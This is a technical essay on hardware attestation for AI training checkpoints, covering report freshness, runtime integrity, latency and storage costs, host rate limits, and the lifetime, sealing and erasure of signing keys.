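Nobody can know a checkpoint's digest before the weights exist. A report that contains the digest must therefore have been made after the weights, even if no verifier sent a nonce. If one did, the report must be later than both:

time of report ≥ max(time the weights existed, time the nonce existed)

Neither value sets a latest time. An operator could keep a checkpoint from March and start the approved program in October. If the program will report on a file from storage, the operator could then obtain a genuine report covering the March weights. The program can prevent this by reporting only on weights it has just trained, but an intruder who controls the guest could bypass that rule.

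The chain of statements doesn't prevent late reports either, because the guest could save all 1,440 statements and request all the reports on the last day. A builder can enforce the order of the reports by adding the hash of each report to the next statement. Report 700 must then exist before statement 701, and anyone who replaces report 700 must also replace every statement and report after it, but the whole series could still be late.

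Only someone who received the report can establish the latest time the hardware could have made it. If an auditor sends a nonce at noon on day 12 and receives a report containing it by 12:05, his records show that the hardware made the report within those five minutes.

### Which component filled in the report data

A valid report shows that something inside the guest supplied the 64 bytes, but not which program did. The documentation for Linux's report interface recommends including a nonce, but the kernel accepts any content. A monitoring tool with administrator rights can request a report over a made-up checkpoint statement, and the hardware will sign it just as it would sign one from the training program.

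A verifier can check how the guest booted and whether the report is genuine, but can't tell which component built the report data. In a talk at HAP '26's *First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT* (2026), Ishikura, Chikara and colleagues proposed addressing this gap with a "pseudo-CA", a small certificate authority inside the guest's kernel. The kernel's records of what it has loaded, the relevant public keys and certificates, and the nonce go into one bundle of evidence, and the guest puts the bundle's hash in the report data.

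This lets the verifier trace the report data to a particular program. But it also puts signing keys back in the guest, which the report-per-checkpoint design was meant to avoid. Stealing a key does less damage than in the attest-once design, because the thief would still need a new hardware report for each false bundle.

AMD's privilege levels offer another solution. Each report includes a level from 0, the most privileged, to 3, and a guest program can request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one. If the reporting code runs at level 0 and the operating system and training program run at less privileged levels, a verifier can accept only level 0 reports, which rules out any that the other software requested. TDX has no equivalent levels, so the builder has to restrict access to the report interface in the guest image, and a reviewer has to confirm that only the training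 program can reach it.

### Evidence of what happened while the program ran

Even when the right program fills in the report data, the data can be wrong about the checkpoint if someone tampered with the program while it was running. Most systems that put hashes of machine-learning files into reports do not rule this out.

*Laminator* (2024) is an early example. It runs training or inference inside an SGX enclave, an Intel technology that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. The enclave hashes the operation's inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the result, which ties a model to its training data. *PAL*M* (2026) uses TDX to apply the approach to large generative models. Its verifier gets the expected values from a trusted party instead of recomputing them. For a training run, that party might be the dataset's publisher, who would supply its digest.

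Builders of ordinary software can also check a build by repeating it and comparing the outputs. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, observe that this confirms the output but not what happened during the build. They therefore attest the build environment and the execution of the build separately. Training teams need such evidence more, because repeating a large run is expensive and often gives slightly different weights.

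The EVOLVE paper, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues), calls the evidence from existing systems "static". That evidence covers the software that the guest started with and any hashes that software later supplied. The paper points to flaws in widely used libraries, including PyTorch and the code that loads saved models. An attacker who exploits one can replace the weights after the program has measured them, without changing the report. *Full Trust Alchemist* criticizes confidential virtual machines in general for the same reason, since their attestation covers only the state at boot.

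EVOLVE's firmware monitor addresses the problem by checking one operation at a time. Before deployment, a modified compiler redirects most memory writes to it, along with all indirect calls, meaning those whose destination isn't known in advance. A verifier then sends the name of an operation, an input and a nonce. The monitor starts the operation and maintains four flags:

- The operation began.
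- The operation finished.
- No memory write broke the rules.
- No indirect call broke the rules.

A write breaks the rules if it would change the input, the monitor or the flags, or if it comes from another operation and would change the output. When the operation ends, the monitor requests a hardware report with

report data = {input, output, flags, nonce}

and the verifier rejects the result unless all four flags are 1. The training program can't reset a flag, since the monitor blocks its writes to that memory.

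Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on an Intel server with decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was about 29 MB. The time for each request, including the report, rose to an average of 1.07 times the baseline for the trees and 2.13 times for the neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. The tasks were very short, and the largest absolute increase was under two milliseconds.

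Those ratios don't apply to training. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, and training changes every weight at every step. With one monitored write per weight, monitoring a model with a billion weights would take 500 seconds per step. The prototype also can't detect writes that happen on a GPU, and it runs programs directly on the firmware, whereas NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel.

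A training job could still use a smaller version of the idea. On AMD, code at the most privileged level could keep a flag in memory that the operating system can't write to, and clear the flag if the training program loads unapproved code. For each checkpoint, it could put the flag in the report data with the checkpoint statement's hash. Each new report would then contain some information about the program's behaviour since launch, although the flag wouldn't reveal an attack that only changed weights in GPU memory.

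## What reports cost in time and storage

A training job that saves a checkpoint every half hour can request a new hardware report each time without significant delay, even on a machine where a report takes more than a second. The delay starts to matter when a job needs a record every few seconds, or when the host limits how often a guest can request a report.

### How long one report takes

Thijsman and colleagues timed AMD's reports on a server with a 16-core EPYC processor. Ten threads inside one guest each requested a report at the same moment. The first report arrived after 4.4 to 4.7 ms and each later one arrived about 4.4 ms after the one before, so the last thread waited about 44 ms. The times at each place in the queue varied little. The interface handles one request at a time, and starting more threads or opening the device more often doesn't speed it up.

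Intel's quotes take longer. A TDX quote on Google Cloud takes about 39 ms, according to *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* by Flashbots, which builds trading software for the Ethereum blockchain and runs some of it in TDX guests. Two simultaneous requests took almost exactly twice as long as one. A single quoting enclave signs for every guest on a host. Flashbots had expected some of the other work to overlap, but on Google Cloud none of it did. A guest on a shared server can therefore wait behind requests from other customers' guests, which the training team can't see or schedule.

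A verifier takes about 0.5 ms to check one of these quotes if it has already downloaded Intel's certificates and firmware data. At that speed, it could check 1,440 quotes in less than a second.

*Proof of Cloud* reports a similar figure for TDX on Google Cloud, about 50 ms over 500 runs. Several of its authors work at Flashbots, so the two results aren't fully independent. On the researchers' own local server, the same operation took about 1.1 seconds. They think the host's configuration probably explains the gap, perhaps because Google caches something, but they didn't isolate the cause. Because the time can differ twentyfold between two TDX machines, a builder has to time reports on the machine that will run the job.

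The same researchers found that a hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed quote, and a virtual one took about 0.3 seconds. Thijsman and colleagues suggest that a virtual TPM might let a guest produce evidence for many parties in parallel. At 0.3 seconds per quote, the virtual TPM would have to handle about 70 requests at once to match the rate of AMD's interface.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a full round trip for a TDX guest with an NVIDIA H200, whereas none of the earlier timings includes a GPU. The guest collected a CPU quote and the GPU's evidence, sent both to a verifier, and waited for the verdict. This took 1.161 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 31 ms.

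That number is too high for a checkpoint scheme because it includes verification, and a training program can store its evidence without waiting for that. It is also too low, because the verifier ran on the same host as the guest, with no network delay, and didn't do every check. It skipped the library call that checks the TDX quote, because the server was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, and it ignored GPU measurements it didn't recognise. The paper doesn't break down the 1.161 seconds by CPU and GPU. Since a TDX quote alone took 1.1 seconds on the local server in *Proof of Cloud*, the GPU may account for little of it.

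EnclaveX also has a faster kind of evidence, which works much like the attest-once design. After a guest and its GPU pass attestation, a central service issues a signing key to a module in the guest's kernel. The module then signs statements about individual applications. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 14.7 ms for this evidence, including verification, about 79 times faster than the hardware round trip. Their test program only exited, and they installed the signing key by hand.

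The published standard deviation for the faster method is 150.8 ms, more than ten times the mean of 14.7 ms. This is impossible for 100 durations, because the standard deviation of 100 numbers that can't be negative is at most √100, or ten, times their mean. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so 14.7 ms is only a rough guide. The large gap between the two methods is still believable, because an ordinary digital signature takes well under a millisecond. Most of the 14.7 ms is presumably spent starting and measuring the program and exchanging messages with the verifier.

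### What a month of reports adds up to

Over 30 days, a job with a checkpoint every 30 minutes needs 1,440 reports, and a job that records something every 5 seconds needs 518,400. The table shows the total time the reports take for each job and the share of the 30 days this represents.

| Evidence | Time for each | 1,440 records | 518,400 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD report | 4.4 ms | 6 seconds (0.0002%) | 38 minutes (0.09%) |
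| TDX quote on Google Cloud | 39 ms | 56 seconds (0.002%) | 5.6 hours (0.8%) |
| TDX and H200, full round trip | 1.161 s | 28 minutes (0.06%) | 7 days (23%) |
| Locally signed evidence, full round trip | 14.7 ms | 21 seconds (0.0008%) | 2.1 hours (0.3%) |

Requesting a new report for each half-hourly checkpoint adds at most 28 minutes a month. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slows training by 10 to 13%, or about three days in a 30-day job. A team that has accepted that slowdown has little reason to object to the time the reports add.

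The totals also count the wait for each report as lost training time, but training usually doesn't have to stop during the wait. Once the program has computed the checkpoint's digest, a background thread can request the report while the GPUs continue with the next step. The report then adds almost no training time. It arrives slightly later, so the program must keep the statement until it can store the two together.

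Reports requested in the background still queue if the program requests them faster than the interface can produce them. If a program makes r records per second and each report takes t seconds, the interface is busy for a fraction r × t of the time, up to a limit of 1. At 1.161 seconds per report, a record every 5 seconds gives a fraction of 0.23, which leaves room for delays. A record every second gives 1.161, which is over the limit, so the queue would grow for as long as the job ran. At the measured speeds, AMD's interface could handle about 227 requests per second and Google Cloud's TDX about 25, if no other guest on the host was requesting reports.

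A job that spans many servers doesn't multiply these waits, because each server has its own processor to sign reports. But reports for guests on the same server are signed one at a time. If ten TDX guests on one Google Cloud host finish a checkpoint at the same time, the last report arrives after about 0.4 seconds.

### What the checkpoint itself costs

Saving a large checkpoint takes much longer than getting an attestation report for it. Suppose a checkpoint is 400 GB, the guest has 16 processor cores that can each hash 2 GB per second, and the storage accepts 10 GB per second. The program then spends 12.5 seconds hashing the checkpoint and 40 seconds writing it. An AMD report adds less than 0.01% to that time, a TDX quote on Google Cloud adds 0.07%, and the full CPU and GPU round trip adds about 2%.

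Both designs need the digest, so switching between them doesn't reduce the hashing time. If training stopped for each hash, 1,440 hashes would take five hours over the month, while the same number of reports would take 28 minutes at the slowest speed. A builder who wants to reduce the delay from producing evidence should therefore start with the hashing, for example by spreading it over more cores or by copying the weights to protected CPU memory and hashing the copy while training continues.

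Under the same assumptions, writing a full checkpoint of this size takes 40 seconds, so a record made every 5 seconds would have to cover something smaller, such as the digest of the data that the program read for the latest steps. For these smaller records, getting a report can take longer than producing what it covers.

### A service that stopped requesting a report per connection

Flashbots stopped requesting new attestation reports for some of its services because each one caused a delay. Its guests communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and a client needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside the guest that a report describes.

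The company first used a protocol from Edgeless Systems that puts the attestation evidence in the server's certificate. It then switched to a stricter method, in which the two sides derived a value from each connection's secret keys and the guest requested a quote with that value in the report data. This guaranteed that the evidence was fresh, and nobody could replay a quote from an earlier connection because it contained the wrong value. Only the client could see the evidence.

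This method requires a new quote for every connection. Flashbots considers this acceptable when two machines exchange small messages over a single open connection. But it was also building a marketplace in which traders' software must send large amounts of transaction data to several guests as fast as possible, over many connections at once. If one host received 50 new connections at once and produced the quotes one at a time, at 39 ms each, the last client would wait about two seconds.

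Most of those quotes would have been unnecessary if clients could remember guests they had already checked. That approach didn't suit the marketplace because a load balancer chooses which guest answers each connection. A client would have had to check the whole fleet in advance, and it had no way to reach a particular guest.

The old protocol also required each guest to get a new certificate from a public certificate authority every time it booted, so that the private key stayed inside the guest. If an authority was down or limited the number of requests, a fleet that had just restarted to install a security fix could not come back into service.

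The replacement puts one TLS connection inside another. The outer connection uses an ordinary, long-lived certificate, which shows that the owner of the domain name endorses the service. That certificate's private key may be outside the guest, so the outer connection provides no more protection than a normal website does. For the inner connection, the guest generates a key pair at boot and makes its own certificate, which contains an attestation quote bound to the public key and the certificate's validity period. A client verifies this certificate the first time it receives it and can save the result. Later connections need no new quote, whichever guest the load balancer picks, because every guest presents its own attested certificate.

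This is the attest-once design with connections in place of checkpoints. The second layer of encryption also takes time, but much less than the quotes it replaced. Setting up the inner connection took about 0.35 ms on top of 0.6 ms for the outer one. Throughput on a short 512 kB transfer fell by 15%, mostly because of that extra setup, and the encryption added about 6% to the time per byte.

Flashbots concedes that the new protocol no longer proves freshness. The guest makes the quote before the client connects, so the quote can't contain a nonce from that client. A short validity period limits how old the evidence can be, but the client can't tell exactly how old it is. The company asks readers for a way to prove freshness without making the verifier wait.

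Flashbots' reasons for the change mostly don't apply to checkpoints. Nobody needs an answer within milliseconds when the program makes a checkpoint, and it makes a few dozen a day rather than many at once. An auditing service would be closer to Flashbots' situation if a thousand users of a model each sent a running guest their own nonce at once. At 39 ms per quote, the last user would wait 39 seconds.

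### Limits on how often a guest may ask

Every AMD server has one security processor, which all the guests on that server depend on for their reports. The host also needs it to start new guests. A guest that requests reports in a tight loop can therefore slow down other guests and delay the launch of new ones.

Glaze, in *[PATCH v6 1/2] kvm* explains why the existing queue doesn't prevent this. In Linux, requests from guests and commands from the host wait for the same lock. Starting one guest can take dozens of commands, each of which needs the lock, and cloud companies care a great deal about how fast guests start. The lock is fair, so it can't give the host's commands priority.

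The patch, posted in June 2025, adds a rate limit to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. By default there is no limit. An administrator can set one limit for all new guests, and a guest's limit can't change after the guest starts. If a guest sends a request too soon, KVM returns a response indicating that the processor is busy. Glaze, in *[PATCH v6 0/2] kvm*, notes that AMD's specification for communication between guests and hypervisors recommends limiting these requests, and leaves the host to choose a limit that keeps the total within what the processor can handle.

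Glaze tested a limit of one request per second on a 256-core AMD machine. All the guests but one requested reports in a tight loop, and the test measured how long the remaining guest took to boot. With 4, 16, 32 or 64 guests, it took about 220 ms, give or take 50 ms. With more than 64, the remaining guest no longer started reliably. If reports took 4.4 ms on that machine too, 64 guests each making one request per second would occupy the processor for 28% of the time.

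A training job that needs a report every half hour, or even every 5 seconds, stays far below a limit of one request per second. Short bursts can still exceed it. A guest that wants certificates with its report may need two requests in quick succession, the first to find out how much space the certificates need. Glaze, in *[PATCH v4 1/2] kvm*, therefore suggested allowing two requests every two seconds as an alternative to one every second. A program that saved its requests until the end of the job would need 24 minutes to get 1,440 reports at one per second.

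The guest also has to respond properly when the host refuses a request. Linux's maintainers accepted code for this in March 2023. Glaze, in *[PATCH v15 1/4] virt/coco/sev-guest*, explains that without this code, a single refusal caused the guest's driver to disable the key it shares with the security processor, and the guest could no longer request reports.

The driver was strict because it encrypts each request under a sequence number, and encrypting two different messages under the same number makes the encryption unsafe. A refused request may never have reached the security processor, so its number is still the next one due. If the driver reported the error and went on to a different request, it would reuse that number.

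The 2023 code keeps the refused request inside the kernel and resends the identical message every two seconds for up to one minute. If the host still returns a busy error, the driver disables the key. A host can therefore stop a guest from getting reports by refusing requests for a little over a minute, whether through malice or a badly chosen limit. The guest normally has to restart to get the key back, which interrupts any training run in progress.

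With a new report for each checkpoint, all later checkpoints from the old boot would lack hardware evidence. A builder who chooses this design should make sure the guest's kernel includes the 2023 change and have the program raise an alarm after the first long delay.

The limit on the host's side does not appear to have entered standard Linux. It was proposed in Glaze (2022), in *[PATCH 0/2] kvm*, which would have allowed each guest two requests every two seconds by default. The June 2025 version still had a bug. It passes the rate where the interval belongs, so a higher setting would slow guests down. An automated build test reported that the code calculates the interval but never uses it. In March 2026, López (2026), in *KVM*, simplified the function that handles guests' requests. That code has no rate check between taking the lock and reading the request, where Glaze's patch would have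 put one. The limit is also not among the changes for AMD guests in Linux 7.2 that Christopherson (2026), in *[GIT PULL] KVM*, listed in June.

A cloud provider can build a limit into its own hypervisor, so a cloud may not behave as standard Linux does. The Google Cloud timings from Flashbots and *Proof of Cloud* are for Intel guests, so they don't show what an AMD guest would encounter there. A builder can test for a limit by requesting reports at the planned rate on the same type of machine. This is safer in a guest that nobody needs, because a strict limit could disable the guest's key.

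### How much space the evidence takes

AMD's firmware specification sets the report size at 1,184 bytes. An Intel quote is usually about 5 kB because it includes its certificates. A signature in Ed25519, a common signing scheme, is 64 bytes.

| Evidence | 1,440 records | 518,400 records |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 signatures | 92 kB | 33 MB |
| AMD reports | 1.7 MB | 614 MB |
| Intel quotes | 7 MB | 2.6 GB |

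The attest-once design adds one report to the first row. Both designs also store the checkpoint statements, and the AMD reports need a few kilobytes of certificates for each firmware version the host used during the run. GPU evidence adds more, but even at 20 kB per checkpoint in total, the evidence for 1,440 checkpoints would take up only 29 MB. A single 400 GB checkpoint is more than 10,000 times larger.

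Report size could matter to a third party that stores records of many jobs, such as the operator of a transparency log. The third party can store a 32-byte hash of each report instead. The training team must then keep the full reports safe, because a hash can show that a report existed but can't replace it.

### When cost should decide

A job that stops training for every report spends less than 1% of its time waiting if the interval between reports is at least 100 times as long as a report takes. That minimum interval is about half a second for AMD's reports, four seconds for TDX on Google Cloud, and two minutes for the full CPU and GPU round trip. Half-hourly checkpoints are at least 15 times as far apart as any of these minimums, so a team that saves checkpoints at that rate should choose between the designs on security and convenience.

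Whether more frequent records are practical depends on the hardware. A record every 5 seconds is practical with AMD's reports and barely practical with TDX quotes on Google Cloud. If every record also included GPU evidence, the records would take up 23% of the job's time unless the program made its requests in the background. On a machine where CPU reports are fast, the program could avoid most of that delay by requesting GPU evidence only at each checkpoint and using CPU reports for the records in between.

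If a program produces records faster than the hardware or the host's limit allows it to request reports, signing the records with an attested key is the only practical choice. At one request per second, a training job that takes several steps per second could not get a separate report for each step.

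## How long the key should live and how it is destroyed

A job that signs its checkpoints can replace its signing key often, because a new key takes well under a millisecond to generate and needs only one attestation report. Anyone who steals a key can sign false statements until verifiers stop accepting it. A shorter lifetime leaves fewer checkpoints in doubt after a theft but gives the verifier more keys to track.

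### Five lifetimes compared

The table shows five key lifetimes for the 30-day run with 1,440 checkpoints. The row for a key kept across jobs is based on twelve such runs in a year, and the row for a key per boot is based on nine restarts.

| Lifetime of the key | Checkpoints in doubt after one theft | What the verifier stores besides the signed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Across jobs, for a year | 17,280 | One public key, and a report if there is one |
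| One job | 1,440 | One public key and one report |
| One boot | 144 on average | Ten public keys and ten reports |
| One interval, such as a day | 48 | At least 30 public keys, with evidence for each |
| One checkpoint | 1 | 1,440 public keys, with evidence for each |

These counts assume that the thief gets only one key. An intruder who stays in the guest can copy each new key as the program makes it. A short lifetime then protects only the checkpoints signed before the break-in, and only if the program has already erased the keys that signed them.

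Using a new key for each checkpoint makes sense only if the evidence for each key takes less work to produce than a hardware report. If each key needs its own report, the key is unnecessary, because the report could contain the statement's hash directly.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service that manages one key pair and uses it to sign the records of every job. Users upload a dataset, a base model and settings. The service trains the model in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an inventory called an AI bill of materials. It doesn't use confidential hardware. Its evidence depends on the service being honest and never running users' own code, so the prototype supports only a few kinds of TensorFlow task.

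Using the same key for every job is convenient for verifiers, who can check any record with a public key they already have. Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But someone who stole the key could sign an inventory for any model and attribute it to any job, past or future. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen key could undermine the signatures, and suggest rotating the key regularly and using a hardware security module, which signs without releasing the key. The module prevents copying, but it would still sign false records for an intruder who controlled the service.

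The AIBoMGen paper also suggests that each organisation using a production version could hold its own signing key. A theft would then affect only one organisation's records. However, an organisation with its own key could sign a false account of its training, and dishonest model creators are one of the threats AIBoMGen is meant to counter. A key generated in a guest avoids this problem, because the organisation that owns the job never holds it.

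### What NIST recommends

NIST, the US standards agency, calls the time during which a key may be used its cryptoperiod. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) suggests a maximum of about one to three years for a private signature key, after which the owner must destroy it. The document is a draft released in December 2025, when NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* listed the previous revision as the published version.

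Barker and Barker call their figures rough order-of-magnitude guidelines. They base the figures mainly on the risk that somebody gains access to the key, which is more likely over two years than one, and less on the risk that somebody breaks the mathematics. More sensitive uses call for shorter periods, but they warn that changing keys often can be counterproductive if the process is prone to error.

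A month-long job is well within the suggested maximum, so that limit doesn't help a builder choose between a key per job and a key per boot, but the guidance on backups and archiving does. Barker and Barker generally advise against backing up private signature keys, because a second copy weakens the argument that only the owner could have signed. They rule out archiving such keys. If someone recovers a key from a backup, the owner should revoke it as soon as possible and generate a new pair if more signatures are needed. These rules support using a key that the job never stores and that disappears when the guest stops.

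The public key can remain in use for years longer than the private key, since verifiers need it for as long as they check old signatures. Barker and Barker note that those signatures become less reliable with time, because attackers have longer to compromise the private key. A verifier can still accept a signature after the private key's period of use has ended if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made during that period.

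They also recommend keeping some information about destroyed keys. If a copy of a supposedly destroyed key turns up, a record of its identifier, type and cryptoperiod helps determine what the key protected. A training team could list the range of checkpoints each key signed, when the guest generated the key and when the program erased it.

### A crash on day 12

Large training runs restart often. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. If interruptions are proportional to the number of GPUs, a server with eight GPUs would have one about every nine months, and a job on 64 such servers would have about seven in 30 days. These are rough estimates, since hardware and software have changed since then.

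Suppose the server in the running example crashes at 12:10 on day 12, ten minutes after checkpoint 552. The attested key existed only in the guest's memory, so it is gone. The checkpoints, the signed statements, the old public key and the old report are all still in storage. A new guest can continue the run as follows:

1. Generate a new key pair and request a report that covers its public key.
2. Copy checkpoint 552 into protected memory, and use only that copy from then on. If the program checked the file in storage and then read it again to load it, the host could swap the file in between.
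3. Verify the old report's signature, certificates and firmware versions, and compare its measurement with an approved value.
4. Compare the old public key with the report data in the old report, then use that key to verify the signature on S[552].
5. Hash the copied weights and compare the result with D[552].
6. Check any outside record of the run for a statement later than S[552].
7. Load the weights and sign a resume statement with the new key.

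The program should finish all checks before it parses the file, because a malicious checkpoint could exploit a flaw in the loading code. The list of approved measurements has to be in the measured image or in something the image authenticates. Otherwise the host could add the measurement of its own software.

The resume statement links the two keys:

R = (run identifier, step number, D[552], H(S[552]), H(new report))

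The next checkpoint statement contains H(R). A verifier who follows the chain back from day 30 reaches R, sees that the new guest accepted checkpoint 552, and uses the old key to check everything before that.

The new key has signed the old guest's last statement, but the old key has signed nothing about the new guest. The operator could start two guests from checkpoint 552, each with a valid resume statement, train them on different data and later show whichever run he preferred. Posting R to a transparency log before training continues would make the second branch visible to anyone who reads the log.

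In a planned restart, the old guest can remove the ambiguity by verifying the new guest's report, signing the new public key as its only successor, and then erasing its own key. This isn't possible after a crash, because the old guest is gone.

### What sealing the key would cost

The job could instead seal the private key. To do this, the guest encrypts the key so that only approved software can decrypt it, then writes it to ordinary storage. On AMD, a guest can ask the firmware for an encryption key derived from a secret in the chip and the guest's measurement. The same image can get the same encryption key after a restart, but only on the same chip, so the sealed key can't be decrypted if the server doesn't recover.

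A key service outside the guest avoids the dependence on one chip. Nikolaichuk (2026), in *Trusted Artifact Provenance (TAP)*, proposes rules for services that release the keys to encrypted files such as model weights. The same rules could apply to a sealed signing key. When a guest asks for a key, the service would:

- send a nonce of at least 16 bytes and obtain evidence that contains it;
- have the evidence appraised, and refuse any guest in debug mode;
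- compare the whole measurement with the approved value, if its policy requires a particular one;
- confirm that the requested file's digest matches a signed record of its origin;
- record its decision in an append-only log before sending anything;
- send the key over a connection that ends inside the guest it has just checked.

Permission for one guest doesn't extend to a restarted guest, or to another guest with the same measurement. After the crash on day 12, the service would therefore have to decide again whether to grant permission.

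TAP is one person's draft with a single prototype. The prototype's code for verifying attestation evidence isn't yet connected to the hardware vendors' libraries, and none of the hardware evidence collected so far contains a nonce from a verifier. The prototype can therefore show that the procedure runs but not that it keeps keys safe.

If the new guest recovers the old signing key, the original report still covers it, so the verifier doesn't need a second report. Reusing the key saves very little time and removes several protections.

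If the key survived a reboot, two statements signed with it could come from different boots, and the verifier could no longer easily catch an operator who splices two runs together.

The key would also outlive the job. Someone who finds a flaw in the image a year later could restart the image, recover the key, and exploit the flaw to sign backdated statements. Fixing the flaw changes the image's measurement, so if the key is sealed to the exact original measurement, the repaired image can't recover it. If the sealing rule accepts both versions, the flawed image can still recover the key.

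Nikolaichuk warns that sealed files have no forward secrecy, so anyone who obtains the encryption key can read a sealed copy for as long as that copy exists. A host that kept a copy of the sealed signing key could open it years later if the encryption key leaked.

Barker and Barker's guidance allows backups of keys that encrypt stored data, because losing such a key means losing the data. A signed checkpoint can still be verified after its signing key is lost, since verification needs only the public key. A job that encrypts its checkpoints may therefore need to seal the encryption key, but it should let the signing key be lost in a crash and make a new one.

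### Erasing every copy

Destroying the key means removing all traces of it, so that nobody can recover it by physical or electronic means. Barker and Barker note that deleting a key may not be enough, that overwriting may take several passes, and that memory can retain traces of a value it has held for a long time. Splitting the key into shares that change frequently reduces this last risk. In a guest, memory encryption also helps, because the memory chips hold only ciphertext and the processor destroys the memory encryption key when the guest stops.

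Copies outside that encrypted memory are a bigger danger, and the builder has to prevent most of them before training starts:

- The program itself may scatter copies in memory. Python, the usual language for training code, offers no reliable way to wipe a byte string. A small separate program in a lower-level language should hold the key. It needs a wiping function that the compiler won't remove as unnecessary.
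- The guest's operating system may move idle memory to a swap file on disk, where the host can read it. The builder can turn swap off or lock the key's memory in place.
- A crash dump writes memory to disk so that developers can look for the fault. The builder should disable dumps or exclude the key's memory from them.
- A snapshot that the host takes of encrypted memory is useless without the processor's key. But hibernation, or a tool inside the guest that saves a whole process, can write the signing key to disk unencrypted.
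- Migration moves the guest's memory, including the key, to another machine. On AMD, the guest policy can forbid the use of a migration agent.

Wiping memory doesn't destroy a key that the guest can derive again. If the program signs with a key derived by AMD's firmware and overwrites it on day 30, the same image on the same chip can request the identical key on day 31. Barker and Barker point out more generally that derived keys are only as secure as the key they come from. The program can't erase the chip's secret, so it should generate its signing key at random. A program that has to derive its key can mix in a random value that exists only in memory, and then wipe that value too.

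Sealed copies of the key cause the same difficulty. The program can overwrite its sealed file, but the host controls the storage and may have kept an earlier copy. A sealed key is destroyed only when nobody can obtain the means to unseal it.

### What a verifier can know about the erasure

No report can prove that a key is gone, because a report describes the guest and does not cover copies elsewhere. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit for keys that identify the ends of an encrypted connection, where the attested protocol by itself shows only that the protected environment has the key. As with the key's generation, the verifier has to rely on the measured code. He confirms that the code keeps the key out of storage and wipes it, and infers that this is what happened.

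The guest's shutdown would strengthen that inference, but the verifier usually has only the operator's claim that the guest shut down. The host could pause the guest just before the wipe and keep it for months with the key still in memory, in case someone discovers an attack.

The program can deal with this by requesting one more report after the wipe. It signs the closing statement, erases the private key, and then asks for a report with

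report data = SHA-256("key erased" ‖ H(public key) ‖ H(closing statement))

The hardware has to sign this record because the erased key no longer can. If the measured program was still running as written, the report shows that it finished erasing the key, so the host can't have frozen the guest before then. A nonce from an auditor, or an entry made promptly in a log, would also show roughly when this happened. But the report can't rule out that an intruder copied the key on day 5.

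A proof of secure erasure would have to show that the device has no room left for the old data. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed such a proof in 2010 for small embedded devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device then answers a question that depends on all of it. If the device has no other storage and can't get help from outside, it must have overwritten its old contents to answer correctly.

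A training server doesn't meet those conditions. Filling 2 TB of memory over a 10-gigabit connection would take only about 27 minutes, but a 32-byte key would also fit almost anywhere on the server's disks or GPUs, and could be sent over the network. The verifier would have to account for all the storage, cut the server off from other machines during the test, and know that no copy of the key had left before the test began, which a test at the end of a job can't establish.

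### Sigstore's short-lived keys

Sigstore, the signing project that the Sentry system uses, normally uses a new key pair for each signing operation. The signer's software generates the key pair, and the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account for ten minutes. The software signs the file, records the signature in a public log, and discards the private key.

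A verifier can check the signature years after the certificate expires, because the recorded signing time, not the time of the check, must fall within those ten minutes. This applies the timestamp rule from Barker and Barker's guidance to a very short cryptoperiod. Someone who recovers the key an hour later can still produce signatures, but can't get a trusted record that dates them within the ten minutes.

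The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing library, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, applies this method to AI models. It hashes the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest Sigstore and its log, Rekor, as future improvements to AIBoMGen.

A Sigstore certificate identifies an account, not the software that made the signature. Someone who steals the account's credentials can obtain a valid certificate for a new key at any time. A training job usually gets its credentials from the operator or the cloud provider, so Sigstore alone shows only that someone with access to the operator's account signed the checkpoint.

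A checkpoint scheme can keep the short lifetime and use a hardware report in place of the certificate. Reports have no expiry date, so the guest would include one in the report data along with the public key:

report data = SHA-256(public key ‖ expiry time)

Flashbots binds a validity period to its connection keys in much the same way. The verifier still needs a log or timestamping service to show when the guest signed each statement. If that service is unavailable, the program has to save the signed statement and try to register it before the key expires.

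### Keys that change while the public key stays the same

Forward-secure signatures can protect old checkpoints without a log or a certificate authority. Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner formalised the idea in 1999. The signer divides time into periods and publishes one public key that covers all of them. At the end of each period, the signer uses a one-way function to derive the next private key from the current one, then erases the old key. Each signature includes its period. A thief who steals the current private key can sign for the current period and later ones, but can't compute the earlier keys.

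A builder can get this property from an ordinary signature scheme such as Ed25519. The guest starts with a random seed and computes a seed and a private key for each checkpoint:

seed[k+1] = SHA-256("next" ‖ seed[k])

private key[k] = SHA-256("sign" ‖ seed[k])

Before training, the guest computes all 1,440 public keys and arranges them in a hash tree, which combines them in pairs until a single 32-byte hash remains. It puts that hash in the report data of one report and keeps only the seed for checkpoint 1. At each checkpoint it derives the private key, signs the statement, computes the next seed, and erases the old seed and the private key.

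With each signature, the guest stores the public key and the 11 hashes that connect the key to the top of the tree. The signature, key and hashes take 448 bytes per checkpoint, or about 645 kB for the run. This is seven times as much as the signatures alone, but less than half as much as storing an AMD report for each checkpoint. The verifier checks the report once, then checks one signature and up to 11 hashes for each checkpoint.

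If a thief copies the guest's memory just after checkpoint 552, he gets the seed for checkpoint 553 and can compute the remaining 888 keys, but none of the 552 earlier ones. If the guest had used a single attested key for all 1,440 checkpoints, the thief could have signed a false statement for any of them.

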